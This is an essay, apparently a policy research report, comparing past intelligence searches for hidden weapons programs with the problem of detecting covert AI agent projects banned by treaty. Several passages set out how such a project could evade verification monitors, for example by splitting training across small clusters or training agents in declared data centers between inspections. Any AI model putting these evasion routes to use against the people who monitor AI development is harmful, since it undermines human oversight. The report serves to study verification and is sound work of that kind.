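# What past searches for secret weapons programs predict about finding secret AI agent projects

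## What monitors would have to find and how to score an estimate

A covert program is weapons work that a government hides from other states and from inspectors. Intelligence services have searched for such programs since the 1940s. They found some early and some very late, and in at least one case they described in detail weapons that did not exist. This record is now relevant to artificial intelligence because some researchers want governments to forbid certain kinds of AI development by international agreement. The same services would then have a new target, the covert agent project, which is hidden development of autonomous AI agents where a rule forbids it.

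### Estimates and the evidence behind them

An intelligence estimate is an intelligence service's written judgement about something it cannot observe directly, usually with a stated level of confidence. Sherman Kent, an early theorist of intelligence analysis at the CIA, used an airfield to explain the idea in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). Once a reconnaissance aircraft has photographed the runway, the airfield's existence is close to plain fact. Its purpose is a matter of judgement, because somebody knows it but the analyst does not. Whether the owners will lengthen the runway is a guess about the future. A search for a hidden program usually needs a picture of a building, a judgement about its purpose and a forecast of when the weapon will be ready.

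The most authoritative American intelligence assessment is the National Intelligence Estimate. *CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013), a case study of the 2007 estimate on Iran, reproduces the official account of how these estimates are written. A senior specialist circulates terms of reference, and one or more analysts, often from the CIA, write a draft. Representatives of the intelligence agencies then go through it line by line and assign a confidence level to each key judgement, while the clandestine service checks that the draft does not rely on discredited sources. The heads of the agencies approve the result. The process normally takes at least several months.

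The evidence comes mainly from four kinds of intelligence collection. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how the early search for the Soviet atomic bomb used all four.

- **Human sources** are spies, defectors and insiders. In 1946 the German physicist Adolf Krebs came back from a job interview in the Soviet Union, crossed into West Berlin and described a uranium plant at Elektrostal, near Moscow.
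- **Intercepted communications** were then mostly letters. German scientists working for the Soviets wrote home, and a postmark gave away where one team was.
- **Imagery** meant aerial photographs, which let interpreters check production figures from a source inside a German chemical works. Satellites do this job now.
- **Open sources** are publications and other public material. The CIA's first nuclear analysts hoped to follow Soviet work largely through scientific papers, until Soviet secrecy dried up the supply.

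A confidence level is the label (low, moderate or high) that analysts attach to a judgement to show how well supported it is. In the definitions that Treverton reproduces, high confidence generally means good information or a question that allows a solid answer. Moderate means credible sources without enough corroboration, and low means fragmentary or doubtful sources. Analysts use separate terms for likelihood. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the ODNI, the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies, defines "likely" as 55 to 80 percent and "unlikely" as 20 to 45 percent. So when analysts tell a government that a secret project is "unlikely", they may mean a chance as high as 45 percent.

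Confidence labels tell a reader less than they seem to. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), the intelligence agencies' own college, found that agencies disagree about the criteria for the labels and that most intelligence products appear to default to "moderate". Even "high" can mislead, because it describes the evidence in hand and doesn't indicate what may turn up later. In 2005 the American agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. Two years later, after new information had come in, they judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its weapons program in 2003.

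The 2007 judgement also depended on a footnote that defined "nuclear weapons program" to include weapon design and covert enrichment, but not the enrichment that Iran had declared as civilian. Much of the public dispute that followed came from readers who missed the footnote. An estimate about AI agents would have the same problem of definition.

### Tool systems and autonomous agents

A tool system is an AI system limited to a narrow task or to answering requests, with a person deciding what is done. An autonomous agent pursues a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. For example, a programmer uses a model as a tool when they ask it why some code runs slowly, read the answer and decide what to change. The system is acting as an agent if the programmer instead tells it to make the code faster, and it edits files, runs tests and tries again for six hours on its own.

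The same trained model can often serve as either a tool or an agent. Further training on long tasks, plus software that feeds its outputs back to it and lets it act, turns it into an agent. A rule that allows only tool systems therefore creates a need to search, because it leaves in place the data centers, chips, engineers and large models, all of which are dual-use, meaning that they serve both a permitted and a forbidden purpose. A satellite photograph of a data center cannot show which kind of system runs inside, so monitors have to see the code or the logs, or talk to a person who has.

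*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a worked-out treaty. It locates the gravest danger in systems that do not remain "passive tools", but its draft mostly limits the amount of computing rather than restricting agents. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 computing operations, requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and forbids clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 AI chip) outside monitored facilities. Inspectors can count chips in a building they know about, but to enforce a rule about agents they would also need to know what the chips are doing.

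Governments are still a long way from either kind of rule. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). He plans to pursue a compact on oversight and independent checks through the G20 in 2027.

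### The proposal to rely on intelligence agencies

Researchers who design such agreements expect spies to do some of the verification. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, June 2026) catalogs 28 mechanisms that governments could use to check compliance with limits on AI research. The paper leaves open which research an agreement would forbid. It does not deal with agents specifically, though a ban on developing them would raise the same difficulty.

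Seventeen of the 28 mechanisms apply to declared organizations or chips, such as resident auditors, automated code review, and monitoring of what chips compute. They do little against an undeclared laboratory. Eight address covert projects. Scher lists these eight in rough order of priority, starting with whistleblowers, then intelligence gathering on known high-risk targets, then intelligence gathering to identify unknown ones. Scher expects these to be the most effective ways to detect a covert project and suggests that the methods might parallel those agencies used against hidden weapons of mass destruction.

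Scher thinks AI research looks harder to detect than its historical analogues, because data centers and chips are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few chips. According to an earlier study that Scher cites, about half of the algorithmic innovations in the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small.

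Some things favor the searcher. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail at scale, so a serious project eventually needs more computing power, which makes it more visible. Perhaps tens of thousands of people can do frontier research, few enough to watch. But watching them becomes less useful as AI systems take over the research, because a covert project then needs only chips and a capable model. Scher is uncertain whether verification would be easy or hard and doesn't estimate any mechanism's probability of detection, so the historical record is the obvious place to look for one.

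### Five questions

"Intelligence failure" is too blunt a term for this purpose. An agency can know that a program exists and have no idea how big it is, or know its size and learn its location after the bomb has gone off. These errors do different damage. The American agencies' early attempts to measure the accuracy of their own assessments did not last, as Marchio (2026), in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, notes, so the scoring has to come from outside. Five questions do most of the work:

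1. **Existence.** Did the agency know the program existed?
2. **Purpose.** Did it know what the program was for?
3. **Size.** Did it know how large the program was?
4. **Location.** Did it know where the work took place?
5. **Timing.** Did it know in time to act?

"In time to act" means while other governments could still inspect, bargain, impose sanctions or otherwise interfere before the weapon was ready. ODNI's standards similarly require analysis to reach readers early enough to be useful.

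A real program counts as missed if an agency did not report it, greatly underestimated its size, or mistook its purpose for a much less serious one. For example, an agency has missed a germ-weapons laboratory if it knows about the site but thinks it is a vaccine plant. A false alarm is a report of a program that does not exist or has ended. Detection lag is the time from the start of a covert program to when a foreign agency knows what it is.

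The answers should be based on what the agency concluded in writing at the time rather than on the best report in its files, because agencies often have the right evidence and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### A worked example: the first Soviet atomic test

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a short memorandum to President Truman, had given mid-1950 as the earliest date by which a Soviet bomb was "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable date. (The scanned CIA original is dated 6 July 1948; one online transcription has 25 July.) Steury found the same projection in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

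The CIA was right about the **existence** of a Soviet bomb program. Its first written judgement on a Soviet bomb dates from October 1946. The detection lag was under two years if the program began with Stalin's 1945 decision to push for a bomb, or roughly three years if it began in 1943, as the CIA later presumed.

Analysts were also right about the Soviet program's **purpose**. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (October 1949) concluded that the explosion, probably of a plutonium bomb, confirmed an earlier judgement that the Soviets were working toward plutonium weapons.

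Analysts badly underestimated the **size** of the Soviet program. In January 1947, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of highly purified calcium a month. The whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except in making uranium metal, and the quantity suggested two large plutonium reactors. The analysts worked this out but discounted it, because prewar geological surveys implied that the Soviets had too little uranium ore for a project on that scale. They concluded that the Soviets had at most a very small pilot reactor. In fact, the Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

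**Location** gets partial credit. Western services had traced German scientists to Elektrostal and to a research site on the Black Sea, but they had no direct evidence of the Urals deposits. Two months after the test, the CIA could still say only that the explosion had happened "somewhere in Siberia".

The estimate's **timing** was wrong. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified documents, describes the CIA director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, telling Congress that the error was only "a few months". That is roughly fair if the error is measured from the earliest date the agency had called remotely possible, since the test came ten months before it. But the test came three years and ten months before the date the agency had called most probable. The most probable date is the one to score, because planners act on what they are told to expect.

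Much of the timing error came from using the American bomb project to estimate how long the Soviets would need. The Soviets knew from the start that a bomb would work, and their spies had saved them a year or two, though the CIA's analysts did not believe that spying had saved them time. An analyst who used OpenAI's or Anthropic's development time to estimate a covert agent project's would risk the same mistake, particularly if the project had begun with a stolen model. Scher doubts that corporate security could keep out a well-resourced state.

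The test itself did not stay secret for long. On 3 September an American aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive debris on its filters, and on 23 September Truman announced the explosion. Three days before the announcement, one CIA paper still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. This kind of air sampling detects a bomb only after it has been tested, too late to prevent its development, and training an AI agent releases nothing comparable into the air.

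Five later cases supply the main evidence:

- **Iraq before 1991:** agencies underestimated a large nuclear weapons effort.
- **Biopreparat:** they missed the scale of a Soviet biological weapons program inside a civilian industry.
- **Libya:** they followed a smuggling network to its customer.
- **Al-Kibar:** they identified a Syrian reactor late.
- **Iraq in 2002:** they reported weapons that did not exist.

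## Listing the forms a hidden program could take: Iraq's nuclear work before 1991

A search for a covert program starts with a list of the forms the program could take. Analysts use the list to decide which buildings to photograph, which purchases to track and what to ask a defector. In the 1980s, the list for Iraq was too short. Western agencies were looking for a plutonium reactor or gas centrifuges, while Iraq put most of its effort into a method they had dismissed decades earlier.

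### The change of method after Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor at Tuwaitha, Iraq's nuclear research center near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium, one of the two materials that can fuel a fission bomb. The other is uranium enriched in the isotope uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium.

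Historians disagree about what the raid achieved. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) argues that it triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before and forced Iraq onto a harder technical route. *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, in The National Interest, summarizes the article as saying that Iraq's nuclear effort was drifting before the raid and that the political push for a weapon was "inconsistent at best". Defenders of the raid reply that it denied Iraq a possible source of plutonium. Either way, Iraq's nuclear work after the raid was secret and took a different form. The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that bombing can drive a program underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security.

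Iraq chose electromagnetic separation as its main method of enriching uranium. The method turns uranium into a beam of charged atoms and bends it with a large magnet, so that the lighter uranium-235 atoms follow a tighter curve and land in a separate collector. The United States used it to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, then dropped it because it wasted huge amounts of electricity and labor, so analysts assumed that no modern program would want it.

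Iraq could accept the inefficiency of enriching uranium with electromagnetic separators because the United States had declassified much of the design, Iraqi factories could make many of the parts, and export controls covered few of the imports. The physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar led the work, first with experimental separators at Tuwaitha and then with an industrial plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. Iraq also tried gaseous diffusion and chemical separation, and in the late 1980s it began building centrifuges with help from German engineers. Western agencies noticed the centrifuge purchases, which matched what they expected a bomb program to buy.

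Tarmiya was hard to recognize from above because it had no conspicuous security fence and its electricity came in through buried cables. Keith Hansen, who helped write American estimates on nuclear proliferation, explains in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation* (2011) that such a site could escape notice because the United States had developed its satellites and analytic methods to watch the Soviet Union's enormous forces and factories. Smaller programs have fewer telltale features, and states often hide them in facilities that also do civilian work. Hansen adds that some governments direct concealment from the top, coordinating construction, purchasing and even diplomacy to support the same cover story.

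### Inspections of the declared buildings

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Tuwaitha about twice a year. They normally went to the places where Iraq had declared nuclear material, checked the reactor fuel against the records and left. Iraqi teams were doing enrichment experiments in other buildings on the same site.

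The inspectors did their assigned job correctly. The declared fuel was all there, and they reported as much. But governments could easily read a clean report on a few buildings as a clean report on the country, and the IAEA had little practical ability to go and look elsewhere. (This case later led to broader inspection powers.)

### How the program came to light

The program was discovered because Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and lost the war that followed. The ceasefire terms required Iraq to declare its nuclear weapons work and accept intrusive inspections, which a new IAEA Action Team carried out. Iraq did not mention an enrichment program in its first declaration, in April 1991.

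An Iraqi defector then told American officials about the electromagnetic work and said that equipment had survived the bombing. This gave inspectors a reason to look for large magnets. In June, Iraqi officials kept the inspectors out of one military site. At another, near Falluja, inspectors photographed trucks leaving with parts of the separators while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment program in early July. In September, inspectors in Baghdad found documents on the design of a nuclear weapon, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a parking lot for four days in a dispute over the papers.

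The coalition's target list shows how little the agencies had known. When the air war began in January 1991, the list contained two nuclear targets, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey Summary Report* (1993). Inspectors later found more than twenty sites involved in the program, including sixteen main facilities.

A short list also made the bombing look more successful than it was. Wartime assessments concluded that aircraft had destroyed 16 of the 21 sites that planners classed as nuclear, biological or chemical. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, pointed out that the list had not covered every such site in Iraq, so the success rate was calculated from too small a total. It also noted that planners classified each site by its main activity. Some weapons sites may therefore have been on the coalition's lists under another heading, so the gap between two and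 twenty may somewhat overstate how many buildings were unknown, though not how poorly the agencies understood what the buildings were for.

### The 1990 plan to use inspected fuel

Iraq had a quicker option than enriching its own uranium. Tuwaitha's research reactors used highly enriched fuel from France and the Soviet Union, and the IAEA was already counting that fuel. After the invasion of Kuwait, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel ordered a crash program to extract the uranium from it and build a single bomb by about April 1991.

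The inspectors would have noticed the missing fuel on their next visit, but Iraq hoped that by then it would be too far along for discovery to matter. Coalition bombing of Tuwaitha interrupted the plan. Inspectors accounted for the fuel after the war but didn't learn what Iraq had intended to do with it until August 1995, when Kamel defected and the government began to admit more. The plan required only a change of use at a site that inspectors already knew well, not a secret mine or enrichment plant.

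### Scoring the case

Dick Cheney, the defense secretary during the Gulf War, recalled in a 2002 speech that analysts had thought Iraq was at least five and perhaps ten years from a bomb, but that it turned out to have been perhaps within a year of one. Cheney was arguing for another war, and his one-year figure is at the short end of the postwar estimates. Weapons experts whom the IAEA consulted in 1992 thought Iraq had still needed three years or more. Tarmiya had only begun to operate in 1990, and the bomb design was unfinished. Even by the longer postwar estimate, the prewar analysts had overestimated the time Iraq needed.

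| Question | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Partly right | Agencies suspected a weapons effort and saw centrifuge purchases, but did not know about the main enrichment program |
| Purpose | Right | They believed that Iraq wanted a bomb |
| Size | Wrong | They missed an industrial program with several enrichment methods |
| Location | Mostly wrong | They knew Tuwaitha but failed to identify most of the other main sites |
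| Timing | Wrong | They expected five to ten years; postwar estimates ran from about one year to three or more |

Iraq therefore counts as a missed program, even though the agencies were right about its purpose. The electromagnetic work went undetected for more than nine years, from around the beginning of 1982 to the middle of 1991, and would probably have stayed hidden longer without the war. Embarrassment over the failure also made later analysts slow to accept that a lack of evidence might mean a lack of weapons.

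### Training a large model from scratch

A list of the forms a secret AI agent project could take should include at least training a large model from scratch, adding agent training to an existing model, and doing small-scale research on methods. These need very different amounts of hardware.

Training from scratch is the easiest form to detect, because it takes many chips, a building to hold them and the electricity to run them. In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though computing power is perhaps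 still the most important resource for research.

An analyst whose estimate of a project's training compute is ten times too high will look for a site ten times too big. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At this rate, 10^26 operations would take about 29,000 H100s 100 days, and 10^25 would take about 2,900 H100s the same time. With cooling, the larger cluster would draw roughly 40 megawatts and the smaller one about 4, which is within the range of an ordinary factory. The outside estimates were wrong about a company that sells its models openly, so estimates of a hidden project could easily be worse.

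Kaplan's figure covers "most" models, so the strongest may be exceptions. A forum user, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, took the news to mean that unmonitored computing might soon be enough for dangerous AI, if it isn't already. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov's point is a good one, but it helps monitors only if the dangerous abilities appear solely in those largest models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has asked regulators since June 2026 to set their threshold at 10^25, because 10^26 could miss capable systems.

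The Chinese company DeepSeek had already shown how much developers can differ in the chip time they use to train similar models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares the company's DeepSeek-V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or somewhat worse. Meta used 30.84 million hours of H100 time. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million hours, or about two months of work for 2,000 chips, on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure. If it is even roughly right, an analyst who took Meta's run as the standard would have expected DeepSeek to use about eleven times as much chip time as it did.

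The computation needed to reach a given level of capability also falls every year. Earlier research estimated that it falls about threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which analyzes models from 2023 to 2025, estimates 16-fold to 60-fold when later stages of training are included. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit whose researchers also wrote the draft treaty that bans training runs above 10^24 operations.) At a threefold decline, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would fall below the treaty's limit in about four years. At MIRI's rates, it would take 13 to 20 months. A treaty that restricted research should slow this decline, but nobody knows by how much.

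### Adding agent training to an existing model

A project that starts with a capable model can skip the most expensive step, which is training one. It could download a model whose developer has released the weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), steal one, or use one that its government legally operates as a tool system. It would then need only the further training and software that turn a model into an agent.

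Kaplan's data suggest how much this later training can add. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were nearly identical in how well they predicted text after initial training, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better result from initial training than o3, but scored 137 on the same index against o3's 149. The test settings varied between models, so small differences may not mean much, and the index covers general capability rather than autonomy alone.

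A covert agent project inside a declared data center is the closest counterpart to Iraq's crash plan, since both start from something inspectors have already counted. The data center could hold the permitted number of chips and the permitted model, and its operators could begin training an agent the day after an inspection without changing anything visible from outside. Inspectors who came twice a year might find a finished agent, or might find nothing if the operators had moved the new weights elsewhere. Catching the work in progress would take continuous monitoring of what the chips were doing, or an informant among the staff.

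It is unclear how much computing the later training needs. It has usually taken much less than initial training, but companies have been spending more on it. If a useful agent needed months of training on thousands of chips, the project would be easier to notice. Monitors would be unwise to assume a project would need that much training, because capable models can already be downloaded.

### Research on methods with a few chips

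The smallest form is research on better ways to train or run agents. Scher's warning that such work could fit on very few chips rests on Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). Barnett, who like Scher works at MIRI, listed 36 innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the computing used in the experiments of the paper that introduced it and recorded the hardware.

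About half would have been possible under a cap of 8 H100s. The draft treaty would allow clusters of up to 16 H100s outside its monitored facilities. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, the basic design of nearly all current language models, reported experiments run on machines with eight older chips that together had less than a tenth of one H100's capacity.

This finding is easy to overinterpret. Barnett counted published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work needed to confirm an idea on larger models. The list covers only initial training, so it omits methods specific to agents. The hardware used for a typical innovation also roughly doubled each year over the several years the list covers. If that trend continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s. However, researchers under a cap would economize on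 hardware, and the published experiments were probably larger than necessary.

A covert laboratory would also have trouble telling which of its ideas were good. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* observes that many past improvements helped more at larger scale, so a test on a few chips can make a valuable method look mediocre. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Henry Josephson and colleagues at the University of Chicago's XLab tried to separate these improvements from ones that help at any scale. Josephson describes the work in *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest post for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. The team added known improvements to a small version of the 2019 model GPT-2, with about 165 million parameters, and measured how much computing each one saved. They classed layer normalization, a technique that steadies training, as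 useful at any scale because it had already sped up the much smaller networks of 2016.

The need for larger tests gives monitors a second chance to detect a secret project, if they watch the larger clusters. A rule that only banned agents would leave those clusters running. Forethought treats the same pattern as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress will fail unless governments limit computing too. Scher describes how a violator could develop the method on a small secret cluster, then use it in a training run on a monitored one. The proposed countermeasure is to review the code of monitored runs for undeclared methods. Such a review would not help if the project also had a large secret data center.

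### Methods that leading companies would reject

Iraq's choice of electromagnetic separation suggests that the list should also include methods that work but that no commercial developer would choose. A company competing for customers wants the newest chips, packed closely together, and a result within months, but a government that cares most about secrecy might accept older chips, a year-long run or a model split across many sites.

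A cluster at the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, but twenty such clusters could do it in about three months if they worked together with no loss of speed. Real networks would lose some speed because chips in different buildings exchange data slowly, though developers have been working on training methods that need less communication. Scher suggests that an agreement might have to ban research on such methods because they threaten the monitoring system. Without such a ban, a search limited to large buildings would miss a project spread across small sites, even if each site were visible in a photograph.

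## Looking for banned work inside a legal industry: the Soviet Biopreparat

Inspectors recognized Iraq's uranium separators once they saw the parts, because Iraq had no innocent explanation for them. Biological weapons are harder to recognize, because the laboratories and fermentation tanks that produce them can also produce vaccines. The Soviet Union used this overlap to hide much of the largest biological weapons program in history inside an apparently civilian industry. For most of the 1980s, Western agencies suspected that the Soviets were cheating, but they had little idea how much until the director of a Soviet institute defected in 1989.

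### A treaty without inspectors

In July 1969 Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons, and that November the United States renounced its own. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. In testimony to the US Congress titled *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) explains that American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and the provisions for on-site inspection from the British draft. The Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its program at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed.

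Moscow seems to have assumed that the Americans would cheat too. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear Blindness*, writes that the Soviets did not believe the United States would be so foolish as to give up its biological weapons. American agencies may have encouraged this mistake. As part of a deception campaign against Soviet intelligence, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent after 1969 to claim that a secret American program continued. The White House and the CIA learned of this in 1971, and the messages stopped. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials, doubts that the deception affected Soviet policy. Soviet intelligence did not locate an American program in two decades, but this did not persuade Moscow to close its own.

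### Biopreparat's cover

Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat in 1973 and 1974 as a civilian front for their secret biological weapons program. It officially belonged to the medical and microbiological industries, but a directorate of the Ministry of Defense funded it, supplied most of its staff and supervised its work, according to Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025). Smithson has visited 16 of the program's facilities and interviewed more than a hundred of its scientists.

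Estimates of Biopreparat's size vary. Davis gives 52 sites and at least 50,000 people, a count that includes workshops, garages and cover operations. Smithson gives just under 40 facilities and about 30,000 people in weapons work, out of roughly 65,000 in the Soviet program as a whole. The rest of those 65,000 worked mainly for the military and the Ministry of Agriculture.

Biopreparat's cover worked because it was partly true. Many of its plants made medicines and veterinary products, some of them for export, and Soviet biology did need modernizing. But Davis estimates that civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any site. Nobody could judge that proportion from a photograph. At Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, the buildings showed no outward sign of the enormous factory inside.

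Most of the staff didn't know the whole truth either. Smithson describes four levels of access:

1. New recruits thought they had taken ordinary research jobs, although they noticed the guards and the rule against talking to scientists in neighboring laboratories.
2. Managers told more trusted scientists about a secret program but said that it was only a defense against American weapons.
3. A smaller group learned that the work was offensive.
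4. Some of these people also learned about specific weapons and how the projects fitted together.

Only a few senior officials could see the entire program. Scientists who objected to the work had no free press to turn to, feared for themselves and their families, and could rarely travel abroad.

### Early suspicions

The Soviet program's open-air testing ground was on Vozrozhdeniye, an island in the Aral Sea that American intelligence began watching in the 1950s. Captured German files pointed to a germ-weapons test site there, and aerial photographs from 1957 seemed consistent with one. But in 1965 analysts declined to classify the island as a test site, partly because its test grids were small and did not resemble American ones. As with Stalin's bomb, analysts were judging the Soviet program by comparing it with the American one.

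After the treaty, the West searched less hard. Davis, who later worked on the problem for British defense intelligence, recalls that governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and let their specialists retire or transfer. Davis calls the underlying attitude "nuclear blindness", the belief that only the size of the bang matters. Some officials also concluded that biological weapons did not work because the Americans had abandoned them, although the American weapons had worked well.

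### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals. The spores came from Compound 19, a military site that was not part of Biopreparat, where maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter in a vent. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects the declassified American files on the case.

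The first public report appeared in October 1979, in a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. The CIA at first found too little evidence to blame a weapons facility. American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted communications from that spring, which they had held for months but had no reason to examine. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and learned that the Soviet defense minister had visited the city.

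By March 1980 an interagency committee was much more confident. Its *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* reported a "high probability" that the Soviets still had an active biological warfare program at the site. The State Department agreed that the accident involved biological warfare stocks but dissented because it saw too little evidence that the facility was currently producing weapons.

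Moscow blamed the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this believable. The CIA had asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and longtime opponent of biological weapons, to examine the evidence. Meselson distrusted the intelligence sources, which were mostly second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk reported nothing unusual. In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet scientists to present their explanation in the United States, and he called that explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax.

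The argument over the cause was settled only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. Meselson then led investigators to the city. They examined autopsy slides and mapped the victims' locations, nearly all of which were in a narrow strip downwind of Compound 19. Meselson published the result in 1994, fourteen years after the American committee reached the same conclusion about the source.

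Meselson and American analysts still disagreed about how much had escaped. He calculated that it was no more than a gram, while they thought it was pounds. The amount is relevant to the laboratory's purpose because the treaty allowed defensive research, and a laboratory doing only that might have had a gram.

Detecting one site also did not lead the agencies to the rest. The Soviets stopped producing anthrax at Sverdlovsk and built a replacement at Stepnogorsk. American officials did not learn the full extent of the new plant until they visited it in 1995.

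### The yellow rain accusation

In September 1981, with the dispute over Sverdlovsk still open, Secretary of State Alexander Haig made another accusation against Moscow, charging that its allies in Southeast Asia were attacking people with toxins that became known as "yellow rain". A special intelligence estimate of February 1982 concluded that the best explanation for all the evidence was that the Soviet Union had developed the toxins and supplied them to Laotian and Vietnamese forces. It attributed thousands of deaths to the attacks.

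This accusation has held up much worse. Meselson and other scientists investigated and argued that the yellow spots on leaves and rocks were bee droppings. Wampler and Blanton say the charge proved "unsubstantiated", though the US government never formally withdrew it. It was probably a false alarm, even though the Soviet Union was breaking the same treaty on a scale that nobody in Washington had guessed.

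Wampler and Blanton think the failure of the yellow rain accusation probably also reinforced Meselson's doubts about the stronger one, over Sverdlovsk, since both came from the same agencies. A government that wrongly accuses a rival of building AI agents could likewise struggle to be believed when it later has a good case.

### Two defectors and a denial

In Frontline's interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, Davis recalls that by the middle to late 1980s, British analysts were convinced the Soviets had a substantial secret program. American agencies had linked at least seven military facilities to it and suspected, partly from reading Soviet scientific papers, that it was using genetic engineering. Not everyone in the CIA was persuaded. Doug MacEachin, its arms control chief, later said these estimates "went beyond the evidence too many times".

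Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, changed this in October 1989 when he defected to Britain during a business trip to France. Davis told Frontline that British intelligence already knew "quite a lot of the bones" but lacked detail, especially about the weapons. Analysts had debated whether any Soviet program was meant for the battlefield or was strategic, meaning able to decide a whole war by attacking large populations. Davis's heart sank on reading the first message about Pasechnik's information, because it showed that much of the program was strategic.

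Even with a witness, the United States and Britain needed more than two years to get an admission. Their ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow in the spring of 1990. (Leitenberg dates it to March and Davis to April, but a Soviet official's notes of the meeting support 14 May.) Internal documents published in Hoffman's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) show that senior Soviet officials chose to continue the cover-up. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, went into a meeting in August 1990 with talking points that included "We have no biological weapons." Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when Western leaders and officials pressed the Soviets to close the program.

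In January 1991 a small American and British team visited four Biopreparat sites. The staff had rehearsed cover stories and hidden what they could move. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, Davis asked for light inside a large steel test chamber, and the hosts said the bulb or switch was broken. When a colleague handed Davis a flashlight, one of the hosts grabbed it and held on for several minutes. The team could still see that the inner door was badly dented, which suggested explosive tests. The hosts said workmen had used a hammer to make the door fit. The visitors went home more suspicious, but the hosts had not admitted anything.

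Yeltsin gave one in early 1992. Later that year Kanatjan Alibekov, now known as Ken Alibek, defected to the United States. As Biopreparat's first deputy director, he was one of the few people who knew the program as a whole. Some of the American debriefers did not believe him, and one scientist dismissed his account of the advanced research as "sheer fantasy". They began to accept it only after a veteran of the old American weapons program joined the sessions. An agency that recruits someone from a covert agent project would likewise need someone who has built agents to take part in the debriefing.

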